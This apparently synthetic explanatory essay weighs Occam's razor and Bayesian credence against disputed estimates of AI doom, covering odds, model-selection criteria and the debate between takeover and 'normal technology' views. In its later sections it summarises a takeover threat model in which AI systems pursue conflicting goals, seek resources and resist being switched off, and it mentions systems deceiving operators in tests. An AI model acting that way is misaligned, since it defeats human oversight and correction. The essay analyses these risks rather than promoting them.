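# Occam's razor and rational uncertainty about the future of AI

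## The claims in dispute and how belief in them is measured

Occam's razor, or parsimony, is the principle that, other things equal, a reasoner should prefer the hypothesis that posits less. People mostly use it to choose between explanations of past events, but in the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) they can also apply it to predictions. One person may think the simplest prediction is that AI will be disruptive but survivable, like earlier technologies, while another may think it simpler to predict that machines will keep getting more capable until humans no longer decide what happens, and each can accuse the other of adding unnecessary assumptions.

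The dispute is about doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI. People who have studied it put its probability anywhere from far below 1% to above 90%. When does a preference for simpler hypotheses help to judge claims about where AI is heading, and when does it only restate what the speaker already believed? And how can someone hold, defend and revise a belief that lies between near-certain doom and near-certain safety? Neither question can be answered usefully until it is clear what each probability refers to.

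### The range of views

Nate Soares, writing as So8res in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), called "AGI ruin" more than 90% likely "in our lifetimes". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Soares reasons that many separate things must go right for humanity to survive. His estimate covers only misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and not deliberate misuse. It already accounts for the chance that humanity avoids the problem altogether, for instance by copying human brains into computers before building AGI.

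In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives about 50% to the claim that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving does not give a date for the deaths. Irving writes that human actions in the next two to ten years will settle the outcome, but the outcome itself could come later. Irving says the number is not precise and offers it as a way of saying that several basic debates about AI remain open.

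Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. That figure is the product of five separate estimates and has no specified time frame.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is at the bottom of the range. In a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September 2026, he put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%, as Joshua Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Huang had called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science. Cristian Dina points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) that the earlier claim was about evidence and the later one about probability. Yann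 LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is about as unworried. He told Emily Forlini, for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity did not worry him "at all".

### The dispute over Hubinger's figure

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the exchange and shows more than 40 million views for the reply.

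Other researchers backed the warning, though often with a different event in mind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but saw several ways AI could go badly for humanity. According to Tom Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Such a loss of control would not necessarily mean extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the 2018 Turing Award winners, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction. A month earlier, he had given CNN a range of 10% to 20% and described all such estimates as wild guesses, as Herb Scribner noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

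The claim also changed when it was reported. Leanne Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gives the probability as 10%, where Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%. The article's summary also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the original post. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low, which would put most of the danger in the later part of the ten years.

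The critics' objections differed. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's accounts of what people inside these companies believe. But he doubted that such people know much about how the world works outside their technical field, and he complained that none of them had explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing every human. In his headline, Marcus denies that extinction will happen by 2030, which is Coxon's date, so someone could agree with him about 2030 and with Hubinger about 2036.

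In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) accepted warning people about the risk but objected to attaching a made-up probability to the warning. Gold wrote that most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and the figure rests mostly on "priors and judgment". The same objection applies to estimates for any event without precedent.

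### What "doom" refers to

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's degree of belief in doom. As Scribner observes, some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four outcomes:

- Extinction: human life ends completely.
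- Near-extinction: the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years.
- Loss of autonomy: AI systems become so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
- Loss of control: AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

Cappelen and colleagues count the first three as humanity failing to survive, exclude mere loss of control, and consider the next few thousand years. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, considers only extinction. The phrase "extinction or permanent disempowerment" falls somewhere between these two definitions. It covers a lasting loss of autonomy and arguably a lasting loss of control, but does not clearly cover a near-extinction whose survivors remain free.

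A person's P(doom) can vary widely with the definition of doom, even when their beliefs stay the same. Suppose someone assigns probabilities to outcomes by the year 2100, giving 5% to extinction, 3% to near-extinction, 12% to loss of autonomy, 20% to loss of control and 60% to none of these. Their P(doom) is 5% by the definition Gowers uses, 20% by that of Cappelen and colleagues, and 40% if loss of control also counts. Cappelen and colleagues note in passing that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. A commenter on Soares's essay similarly objected that "ruin" needs spelling out, because an AI might do things people do not want without driving anyone extinct.

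An estimate of the risk from AI also depends on which causes it counts. Besides the 2.6% for misaligned AI, Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps an 8% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two possibilities do not overlap, the total is between 10% and 11%, about four times the 2.6% that people are likely to quote.

Then there are dates. Suppose someone gives exactly 10% to extinction within ten years and thinks every year equally dangerous. The yearly risk *h* then satisfies (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9, which makes it about 1.05%. Counting from September 2026, the same belief comes to about 4.4% by the end of 2030 and about 41% over fifty years. Anyone who thinks the risk is low now and rising, as Hubinger apparently does, would put less than 4.4% on the years to 2030. So part of the distance between Hubinger and Huang is the distance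 between a decade and a shorter window. (Read literally, Huang's sentence is about one year.)

Some of the disagreement comes from predicting different events by different dates, but a good deal would remain if everyone were talking about the same event and date. Even 2% is a different claim from 0%, and Huang rejects the doomsday predictions in general. At a steady 1.05% a year, the risk would take nearly 220 years to reach Soares's 90%, and Soares was talking about a lifetime. Hubinger did say "more than" 10%, so the true gap may be smaller.

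### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that the claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means finding the claim and its denial equally believable. Expressing a belief as a number lets people weigh it against what is at stake. Gowers remarks that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population.

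A conditional probability is the probability that one thing happens if another does. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim, and a reader can be nearly certain of it while giving extinction a much lower probability. If that reader thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence, their probability of extinction by that route is also about 50%. A second reader might be sure that superintelligence is coming and think humanity has an even chance of surviving it. Both would report a P(doom) of about 50%, though they disagree about how likely superintelligence is to be built and how likely humanity is to survive it.

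A credence can also be expressed as odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial. A credence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two recovers the credence, so 4 to 1 becomes 4/5. Soares's 90% is 9 to 1, Irving's 50% is 1 to 1, Hubinger's 10% is 1 to 9, and the 2.6% of Bentham's Bulldog is about 1 to 37. Scribner's list also includes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, which is 9,999 to 1. Differences near the ends of the scale are easier to see in odds than in percentages. For example, the odds for 99.99% are about a hundred times the odds for 99%.

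Odds are also the easiest form in which to change one's mind. A prior is the credence held before a given piece of evidence is taken into account. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence bears on the claim: it is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects them:

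new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The credence in the claim given the evidence equals the prior credence in the claim, times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The credence in the denial has the same form. Dividing the first credence by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves the line above.

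Suppose a person has a 10% credence in doom by some fixed date, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a credence of 4/13, or about 31%.

The same calculation can be done by counting. If 100 of 1,000 possible futures that looked equally likely beforehand end in doom, and the evidence appears in 40% of those and 10% of the other 900, then it appears in 40 doomed futures and 90 safe ones. The probability of doom given the evidence is 40 out of 130, which is again 31%. Frequencies of 80% and 20% would give the same result, because only their ratio matters. So even evidence that is quite likely given doom does not change the odds if it is just as likely given safety.

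If the evidence had been four times as likely under the denial, the odds would have dropped to 1 to 36, or 2.7%, almost exactly Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. Moving from 10% to 90% requires a likelihood ratio of 81, which can come from one very striking observation or from several weaker ones whose ratios multiply. A prior of exactly zero never moves, since zero times any finite ratio is zero. Huang probably said 0% for emphasis, but no evidence of finite strength could change the estimate of someone who meant it literally.

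If two people start at 10% and 90% and agree that a new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the first moves to 31% and the second to 97%. Their odds differ by a factor of 81 both before and after the evidence. Bayes' rule requires a prior but provides no way to choose one. Occam's razor is one of the oldest proposals for how to do so.

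## What Occam's razor says and when it points to the truth

The fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many medieval philosophers held the same view under Aristotle's influence. Ockham's sentence doesn't specify what to count or what the plurality must be necessary for. Modern users of the razor count different things, and a hypothesis can be simpler by one count and more complicated by another.

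### What people count

When they apply Occam's razor, philosophers mostly count kinds of thing. For example, someone who thinks the mind is nothing more than the brain posits one basic kind of thing, while a dualist posits two.

One can also count individual things of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives an example from the 1930s, when physicists noticed that half a unit of spin went missing whenever certain radioactive atoms emitted an electron. They proposed that one unseen particle, the neutrino, carried it away. Ten neutrinos with a twentieth of a unit each would have explained the missing spin equally well. But if such particles existed, a twentieth of a unit should have gone missing in some other experiment, and it never had. So physicists had a reason besides the number itself to prefer one neutrino to ten.

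Statisticians count adjustable parameters, the numbers that a hypothesis leaves open until someone fits it to data. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, has two, and a parabola, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², has three. Computer scientists often use description length, the number of symbols it takes to write the hypothesis down.

These counts can conflict. Astronomers explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by positing another planet, Neptune, rather than complicating the laws of motion. People can also count kinds differently, since it is not obvious whether a new particle made of familiar parts is a new kind. Similarly, an AI takeover would be a new kind of event, but a forecast of continued human control may need an extra explanation of why very capable machines would remain obedient, so anyone who calls one of these forecasts simpler has to say what they are counting.

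The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes believing the simpler hypothesis from adopting it as a working theory. A company can plan next quarter around a straight-line forecast because the line is easy to use, but believing the forecast requires some reason to think simpler hypotheses are more often true.

### Silence and denial

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. If A is enough to explain what people have observed, someone following the razor of silence does not also assert B, while someone following the razor of denial asserts that B is false.

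Research on chimpanzees provides an example. In experiments that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, experimenters took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees switched to behaviour that the experimenters could not see. Perhaps chimpanzees form beliefs about what people see, or perhaps they only learn how people behave. A sceptic who applies the razor of silence says that learning about behaviour is enough to explain the results, and leaves open whether chimpanzees also read minds. A sceptic who applies the razor of denial concludes that they do not. (Defenders of mind reading appeal to simplicity too, because a single ability would explain many experiments that otherwise need a separate explanation each.)

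Saying that A exists while staying silent about B is at least as likely to be correct as saying that both exist, because the probability of both can never exceed the probability of A alone. This rule doesn't support denying that B exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober points out that neither "B exists" nor "B does not exist" follows from the other, so the rule can't show which is more probable.

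For example, let A be the claim that AI systems will keep getting more capable, and B the claim that they will eventually take control from humans. Someone who gives A 90%, and B 30% if A is true, has a credence of 27% in "A and B" and 63% in "A and not B". Someone who also gives A 90%, but gives B 70% if A is true, has a credence of 63% in "A and B" and 27% in "A and not B". Both are more confident of A than of "A and B", as they must be, but they disagree about whether a takeover is likely. Someone who argues that there will be no takeover because the evidence so far can be explained without one has gone from not asserting B to asserting that B is false.

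That is sometimes reasonable. If B would probably have left traces by now and nobody can find any, their absence is evidence against B. But a takeover ten years away may not have left many traces yet.

### The past success of science

In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (2009), Michael Huemer examined four explanations of why simpler theories might tend to be true and asked whether they carry over from science to philosophy. One can also ask whether they apply to forecasts of AI.

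One argument for Occam's razor is based on the track record of science. Scientists have discovered a great deal, and the best explanation is that their methods lead to the truth. A preference for simplicity is central to those methods, so simplicity is probably a mark of truth. Huemer worries that this argument may be circular. If "best explanation" just means "simplest explanation", the argument assumes its own conclusion. It also doesn't explain why simplicity helps, so we can't use it to work out where else simplicity will help.

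The razor's historical record is mixed. *Razor sharp* reports that Arthur Koestler pointed out that Copernicus needed about as many circles as Ptolemy, and that Thomas Kuhn denied that the Copernican system was significantly simpler, though people often say it was. *Elegant Science* quotes Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, as saying that the razor "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over the distribution of species, which Darwin explained by migration across a fixed geography. His theory was more economical than its rivals, which needed vanished land bridges or moving continents, but it wrongly assumed that the continents stay in place.

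The argument from past success requires a field in which people have applied the preference for simplicity many times and checked the results. Huemer thinks philosophy has no such record. Forecasts of whether AI will end or disempower humanity also lack one. Forecasts of next year's AI test scores are easier to check, but success with them would carry over to forecasts of extinction only if the two kinds of forecast were alike in whatever makes simplicity useful, and the argument includes no explanation of what that is.

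### The lower bound on complexity

A theory can posit zero unseen planets or any larger number, so complexity has a lower limit but no upper limit. If a person gives some credence to theories at every level of complexity, those credences must shrink towards zero as complexity grows, because they have to add up to 1. Credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would work. The statistician Harold Jeffreys defended a rule like this, in which each extra unit of complexity halves a theory's prior probability.

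However, the credences only have to shrink eventually. They could be 10%, 10%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving from the third term. This series also adds up to 100%, but it makes the third degree of complexity the most probable. Huemer replies that a peak like this looks arbitrary without some special reason for it. The reply is fair, but an argument that depends on it is no longer a proof.

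Karl Popper raised a different objection. If a straight line counts as a parabola with *c* = 0, then "the curve is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the curve is a parabola". One fix is to require that *c* is not zero, so that the two hypotheses exclude each other.

The argument also requires an endless series of rival theories, each positing more things of the same kind than the one before. Theories with one, two or three new planets form such a series. Doom and survival do not, because they are the two possible answers to one question. Some narrower questions about AI do have the right form, such as how many times the growth of AI capabilities will change speed, but it would take much more argument to get from a credence about changes of speed to a credence about doom.

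### The number of complex theories

Complex theories usually outnumber simple ones, since each extra thing that a theory posits can have many different properties. Suppose there are two simple theories and ten complex ones, and the truth is equally likely to be in either group. Each simple theory then has an average probability of 25%, and each complex one 5%.

This reasoning works even if the truth is probably complex. If the complex theories get 70% as a group and average 7% each, the simple theories still average 15% each, so a typical simple theory is more probable than a typical complex one.

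This matters for AI because doom could happen in many ways. Any one detailed story of how machines take control should get a very low credence, but a thousand mutually exclusive stories at 0.03% each add up to 30%. The same is true of detailed stories in which everything goes well. Gary Marcus complains that nobody has explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. His complaint is weaker than it looks if he means only that each story is improbable, though it bears on the total probability of doom if he means that none of the stories is plausible at all.

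This argument requires a non-arbitrary way of sorting theories into groups. Huemer could not find one for theories of mind. At least three theories hold that reality has one basic kind of state, while only one is dualist, so the supposedly simpler group has more theories. With AI, the number of doom scenarios depends on how finely someone divides them, so counting them can lower the credence in each scenario but cannot determine the overall credence in doom.

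### The likelihood account

Huemer finds the fourth explanation the most promising. A simple theory usually allows fewer observations than a complicated one, so it is more impressive when the observations fit it.

Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes. A simple theory allows only the first two, with a probability of 1/2 each, so either of the others would refute it. A more flexible theory allows all four, with a probability of 1/4 each. If the first outcome occurs, both theories fit the evidence, but the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2 to 1 in favour of the simple theory. Someone who began with a credence of 50% in the simple theory, and the rest in the flexible one, would move to 67%, and someone who began at 10% would move to 18%.

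This argument does not assume that simple theories are more probable at the outset. The same reasoning explains why a line can be better supported than a parabola. Some parabola passes as close as one likes to any three points, so a good fit to three points is no evidence for the family of parabolas. Three points rarely fall on a straight line by chance, so when they do, they are strong evidence for a line.

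*It's all in your head* (2026) contrasts this automatic razor with the earlier practice of Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys, who assigned higher priors to simpler laws by hand. In the automatic version, the probability a model gives the data is its fit at its best setting multiplied by the Occam factor, which is roughly the share of its settings that fit about that well. If a parameter could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 and only a stretch of width 2 fits the data, the factor is 1/50. The data then favor a rival without that parameter by 50 to 1 if it fits equally well, but they favor the flexible model by 2 to 1 if its best setting makes the data a hundred times as probable as the rival does.

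It is easy to count this advantage twice, because it appears in either the likelihood or the prior, depending on what one compares. The likelihood account compares whole families, such as "some straight line". A specific line and a specific parabola that both fit the data have about the same likelihood, but Huemer points out that the parabola has the lower prior, because it specifies three numbers instead of two.

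Huemer tests the account on a household example. A lamp and a computer shut off at the same moment. A power cut explains this with one cause, and a burnt-out bulb plus a computer crash explains it with two. Almost anyone would think the power cut more likely. If two unrelated failures happened at random times in the same six months, the chance of both falling within the same minute would be about 1 in 260,000.

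Now suppose the owner comes home after six months away and finds both devices off. The power cut is still the simpler hypothesis, but it would have to be in progress around the moment of return. A single four-hour cut at a random time has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of covering that moment. It is much less surprising for a bulb and a computer both to fail at some point in half a year. Huemer thinks simplicity is irrelevant here, so the power cut gets no bonus for it that some other virtue would have to outweigh.

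People may find it hard not to give simpler explanations extra credence. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people tended to choose the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data, even when this was a bad strategy. This preference was in line with formal theories that penalise flexibility. The feeling that a forecast is simple is therefore weak evidence that the conditions for using the razor hold.

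Claims about the future of AI only partly meet those conditions. On the likelihood account, a theory gains support by fitting data that people have gathered, and Huemer says that a simple theory gets no advantage from data that nobody has collected. The observations that would best distinguish doom from survival are still in the future.

Hypotheses about AI can still assign different probabilities to the record so far. "AI never takes control" and "AI takes control in some year" can differ in this way, because the year is an adjustable parameter. If someone at the end of 2016 spread their probability for that year evenly over 2017 to 2036, half of the possible years will have passed by the end of 2026. If there has been no takeover by then, that record had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 against a takeover. A credence of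 50% in a takeover would fall to 33%. But someone who never expected a takeover before 2027 gets a ratio of exactly 1, so the record gives them no further reason to favor the simpler hypothesis.

### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a formula for trading simplicity against fit. It scores a model as follows, and the lowest score wins:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 log *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *L* is the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting parameter values, and the logarithm is natural. The penalty is there because tuning a model to data also tunes it to their noise, so the fit to old data exaggerates how well the model will do on new data, by about one unit of log *L* per parameter.

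Suppose that the best line has a log *L* of −50 and the best parabola −49.5. The line scores 4 + 100 = 104 and the parabola 6 + 99 = 105, so the line has the better score although the parabola fits slightly better. If the parabola had reached −48, it would have scored 102 and beaten the line. An extra parameter improves the score if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

The Bayesian information criterion sets a different penalty, replacing 2*k* with *k* log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. With 100 points, an extra parameter has to make the data ten times as probable. The parabola at −48 makes them only 7.4 times as probable as the line does, so a statistician would select the parabola by Akaike's criterion and the line by the Bayesian one. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sober and Malcolm Forster, is that Akaike's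 criterion is for finding models that predict accurately, while the Bayesian one is for finding models that are probably true.

Akaike's result applies to new data from the same process that produced the old data. That condition may roughly hold when someone extends a curve of AI test scores by a few months. It is much more doubtful when someone forecasts the arrival of machines that outperform people at everything, because the process might change. A claim like "humanity will keep control" also has no *k* or *L* until someone turns it into a statistical model.

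### Description length and the choice of language

Counting symbols looks more general, since people can write any hypothesis down. A common rule makes a hypothesis's prior proportional to 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the length of its shortest description in binary digits. Each extra digit halves the prior, so a hypothesis ten digits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 as much credence.

The length depends on the language, though. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of coordinate systems, where an equation that is simple in one may be complicated in another. The circle of radius 5 around the origin is *x*² + *y*² = 25 in ordinary coordinates and just *r* = 5 in polar ones.

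The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how this can cause trouble for predictions. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and is examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" is the shorter law in English, but "all emeralds are grue" is shorter in a language that has "grue" as a basic word and no word for green. That law predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

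"Humans are in control" and "the most capable agents are in control" both describe recorded history fairly well, because humans have been the most capable agents throughout. But they make opposite predictions for a world in which machines are more capable than people. Both claims are short, so we can't decide which will hold in that world by counting words.

A partial defence is that a fixed program can translate one computer language into another, so the two description lengths of a hypothesis can differ by at most roughly the length of the translator. With enough data, that difference stops mattering. But a translator of only twenty binary digits can change the prior odds by a factor of about a million, and people arguing about an unprecedented event don't have enough data to outweigh that.

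### Sterkenburg's means-ends argument

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: The Core Argument* (Tom Sterkenburg, 2024) defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Its sequel, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (Sterkenburg, 2026), extends the defence to richer classes of hypotheses.

Suppose a computer program has to learn which pictures from an underwater camera show a sea bass. The program has two numbers for each picture, the size and the brightness of the main object, so each picture can be plotted as a point in a square. The programmer chooses a class of rules, such as all the straight lines that divide the square into "bass" and "not bass". The program then selects the rule in that class that makes the fewest mistakes on pictures that people have already labelled.

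If the class is too rich, some rule in it will fit the labelled pictures by luck and fail on new ones. One measure of richness is the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot split any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is three. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. The sine curves sin(*αx*) have a single parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are sets of points of every size that they can label in any way with a suitable *α*.

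Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a finite dimension is exactly what guarantees that error on a large enough sample is a good guide to error on new cases, for every rule in the class at once. With probability 1 − *δ*, the gap between the two errors is at most a constant times

√((*d* − log *δ*) / *m*)

where *d* is the VC dimension and *m* the number of labelled examples. With *δ* = 0.05, a class of dimension 100 has a margin about four times as wide as a class of dimension 3.

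Sterkenburg argues from this theorem that people should keep the class as simple as their knowledge of the problem allows, because they should want the guarantee and need a simple class to get it. If the true rule for recognising sea bass is extremely complicated, even the best line will probably make many mistakes on the labelled pictures, and the programmer can see that lines are not good enough.

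In practice the simple classes are often too restrictive. In the sequel, Sterkenburg therefore starts with a rich class, divides it into layers of increasing dimension, and adds a penalty for selecting a rule from a higher layer. If the rich class has dimension 100 and the best rule is already in the layer of dimension 25, the guaranteed margin is about half as wide as it would be if the programmer simply selected the best-fitting rule from the whole class. If the best rule is only in the top layer, the margin by the same formula is about 2% wider. The programmer can therefore gain a lot and lose only a little, without having to believe that the truth is in a low layer.

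Forecasters of AI doom cannot rely on the same argument. The theorems assume that the old and new cases come independently from one stable source, and there is no sample of civilisations that have built superintelligence. A programmer can also try again after a bad result, whereas someone who wrongly predicts survival may not get the chance. Even within machine learning, Sterkenburg notes, engineers now get good results from extremely rich classes of hypotheses without any explicit penalty for complexity, which the classical theory does not explain.

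### Dominitz and Manski's objection

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the razor as a guide to truth. They do so while criticizing a definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who average an agent's performance over all possible environments and give simpler environments more weight. In the version revised in May 2026, Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They know of no "serious foundation" for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They add that simple and complex things coexist throughout the universe, from elementary particles to galaxies.

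*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who holds that simplicity is evidence for truth and that this is a basic principle that doesn't depend on experience.

Most everyday uses of the razor are indeed vague, and a weighting like Legg and Hutter's does build simplicity into the prior. But the likelihood account has the foundation that Dominitz and Manski could not find. If one theory gave an observed outcome a probability of 1/2 and another gave it 1/4, Bayes' rule doubles the odds on the first. Nobody has to define simplicity or assume that nature is simple, so the coexistence of particles and galaxies is no objection to this account.

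Their criticism is much stronger when everything anyone has observed is equally probable under each rival hypothesis, which is the situation they study as economists. In July 2025, 67.1% of households responded to the main US labour force survey. If half of the respondents to a survey with that response rate answered yes to some question, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%, depending on those who did not respond. The simplest assumption is that they resemble the respondents, but the answers received are no more probable on that assumption than on any other. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would not help. Dominitz and Manski would rather report what follows from each plausible assumption than use simplicity to choose one.

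If two hypotheses about AI have the same implications up to the day when machines surpass people and differ only about what comes after, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 on all evidence from before that day, however much accumulates. Calling one of them simpler adds no evidence. When hypotheses also differ about present AI systems, for example about how often those systems deceive their operators in tests, evidence can already favor one over another.

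## Which view of the AI future should count as the default

When the evidence so far fits two forecasts equally well, people often argue about which one should be the default, and each side wants the other to bear the burden of proof. Someone who expects humans to stay in charge may call this the ordinary expectation and ask anyone who predicts doom to prove it. Someone who expects doom may answer that nobody has shown how people would keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

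### What each side has to assume

An AI takeover requires at least four things: somebody builds very capable systems, the systems have goals that conflict with human interests, people fail to correct them, and the systems are powerful enough to win.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual reasons for expecting all this. People find it hard to state exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and acquire resources, because both help it achieve that goal. A system that can improve its own design might quickly overtake its makers. If they then notice a problem and try to switch it off, it will probably resist, and they will probably fail.

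Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in this reasoning. Grace doubts that useful systems will pursue their goals so single-mindedly. A program could tidy a house by following a huge list of if-then rules, none of which would lead it to seek power for the sake of tidiness. Grace also points out that people's values differ, so an AI system's values don't have to match any one person's perfectly. Image generators have learned faces well enough that they rarely leave out the nose, and systems might learn values about as well, though Grace says nobody knows how close a match is close enough.

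Survival also has requirements, which could be met in several ways. Something might stop AI from ever becoming capable enough to take over. Developers might succeed in giving capable systems acceptable goals, people might maintain lasting oversight of systems with bad goals, or governments might ban dangerous kinds of AI. Cappelen and colleagues classify stories of survival in much the same way.

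Survival isn't the more economical hypothesis just because any one of these would be enough for it, while a takeover requires all four of its conditions. The list for survival is mostly the list for doom with each item negated, and it leaves out how long each item has to last. Oversight has to work on every sufficiently dangerous system, and a ban has to hold for as long as anyone could build one, whereas a takeover has to succeed only once. Someone who finds the case for doom unproven can decline to assert it, which is the razor of silence. Asserting survival is a further step that relies on the razor of denial.

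### How the description changes the simplest story

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has two premises. AI will probably change life on Earth more in a short time than anything since our species appeared, and rapid change is hard to steer when powerful parties want different things. The change might therefore go very badly for humanity. The argument doesn't require scheming machines or an intelligence explosion.

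The reassuring story can be even shorter. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, SE Gyges regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the same way as physics or biology, though perhaps more so. *The future will be weirder than that* rules out the moderate future that many people take for granted, arguing that either AI progress will slow down or stop, or superintelligence will make the world radically strange.

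All three descriptions are brief because each states a disputed assumption in one or two words. People who think AI is a normal science and people who expect it to bring the fastest change in human history will reject each other's descriptions. Gyges also grants that AI has no equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples for governments to lock up, so calling it "normal" includes a prediction that other precautions will be good enough. The two-premise argument shows only that a bad outcome is possible, and its author declines to say how likely it is.

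### AI as normal technology

The best-developed case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society over decades, through the same institutions and slow adjustments as earlier technologies, while people remain in control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

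In their account, AI changes the economy in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn the method into products. Individuals and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

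Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays in AI whenever mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played chess against itself and within hours could beat any human. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars crash in order to learn. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In November 2026 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel still thought people were adopting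 the technology in an ordinary way, according to *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*.

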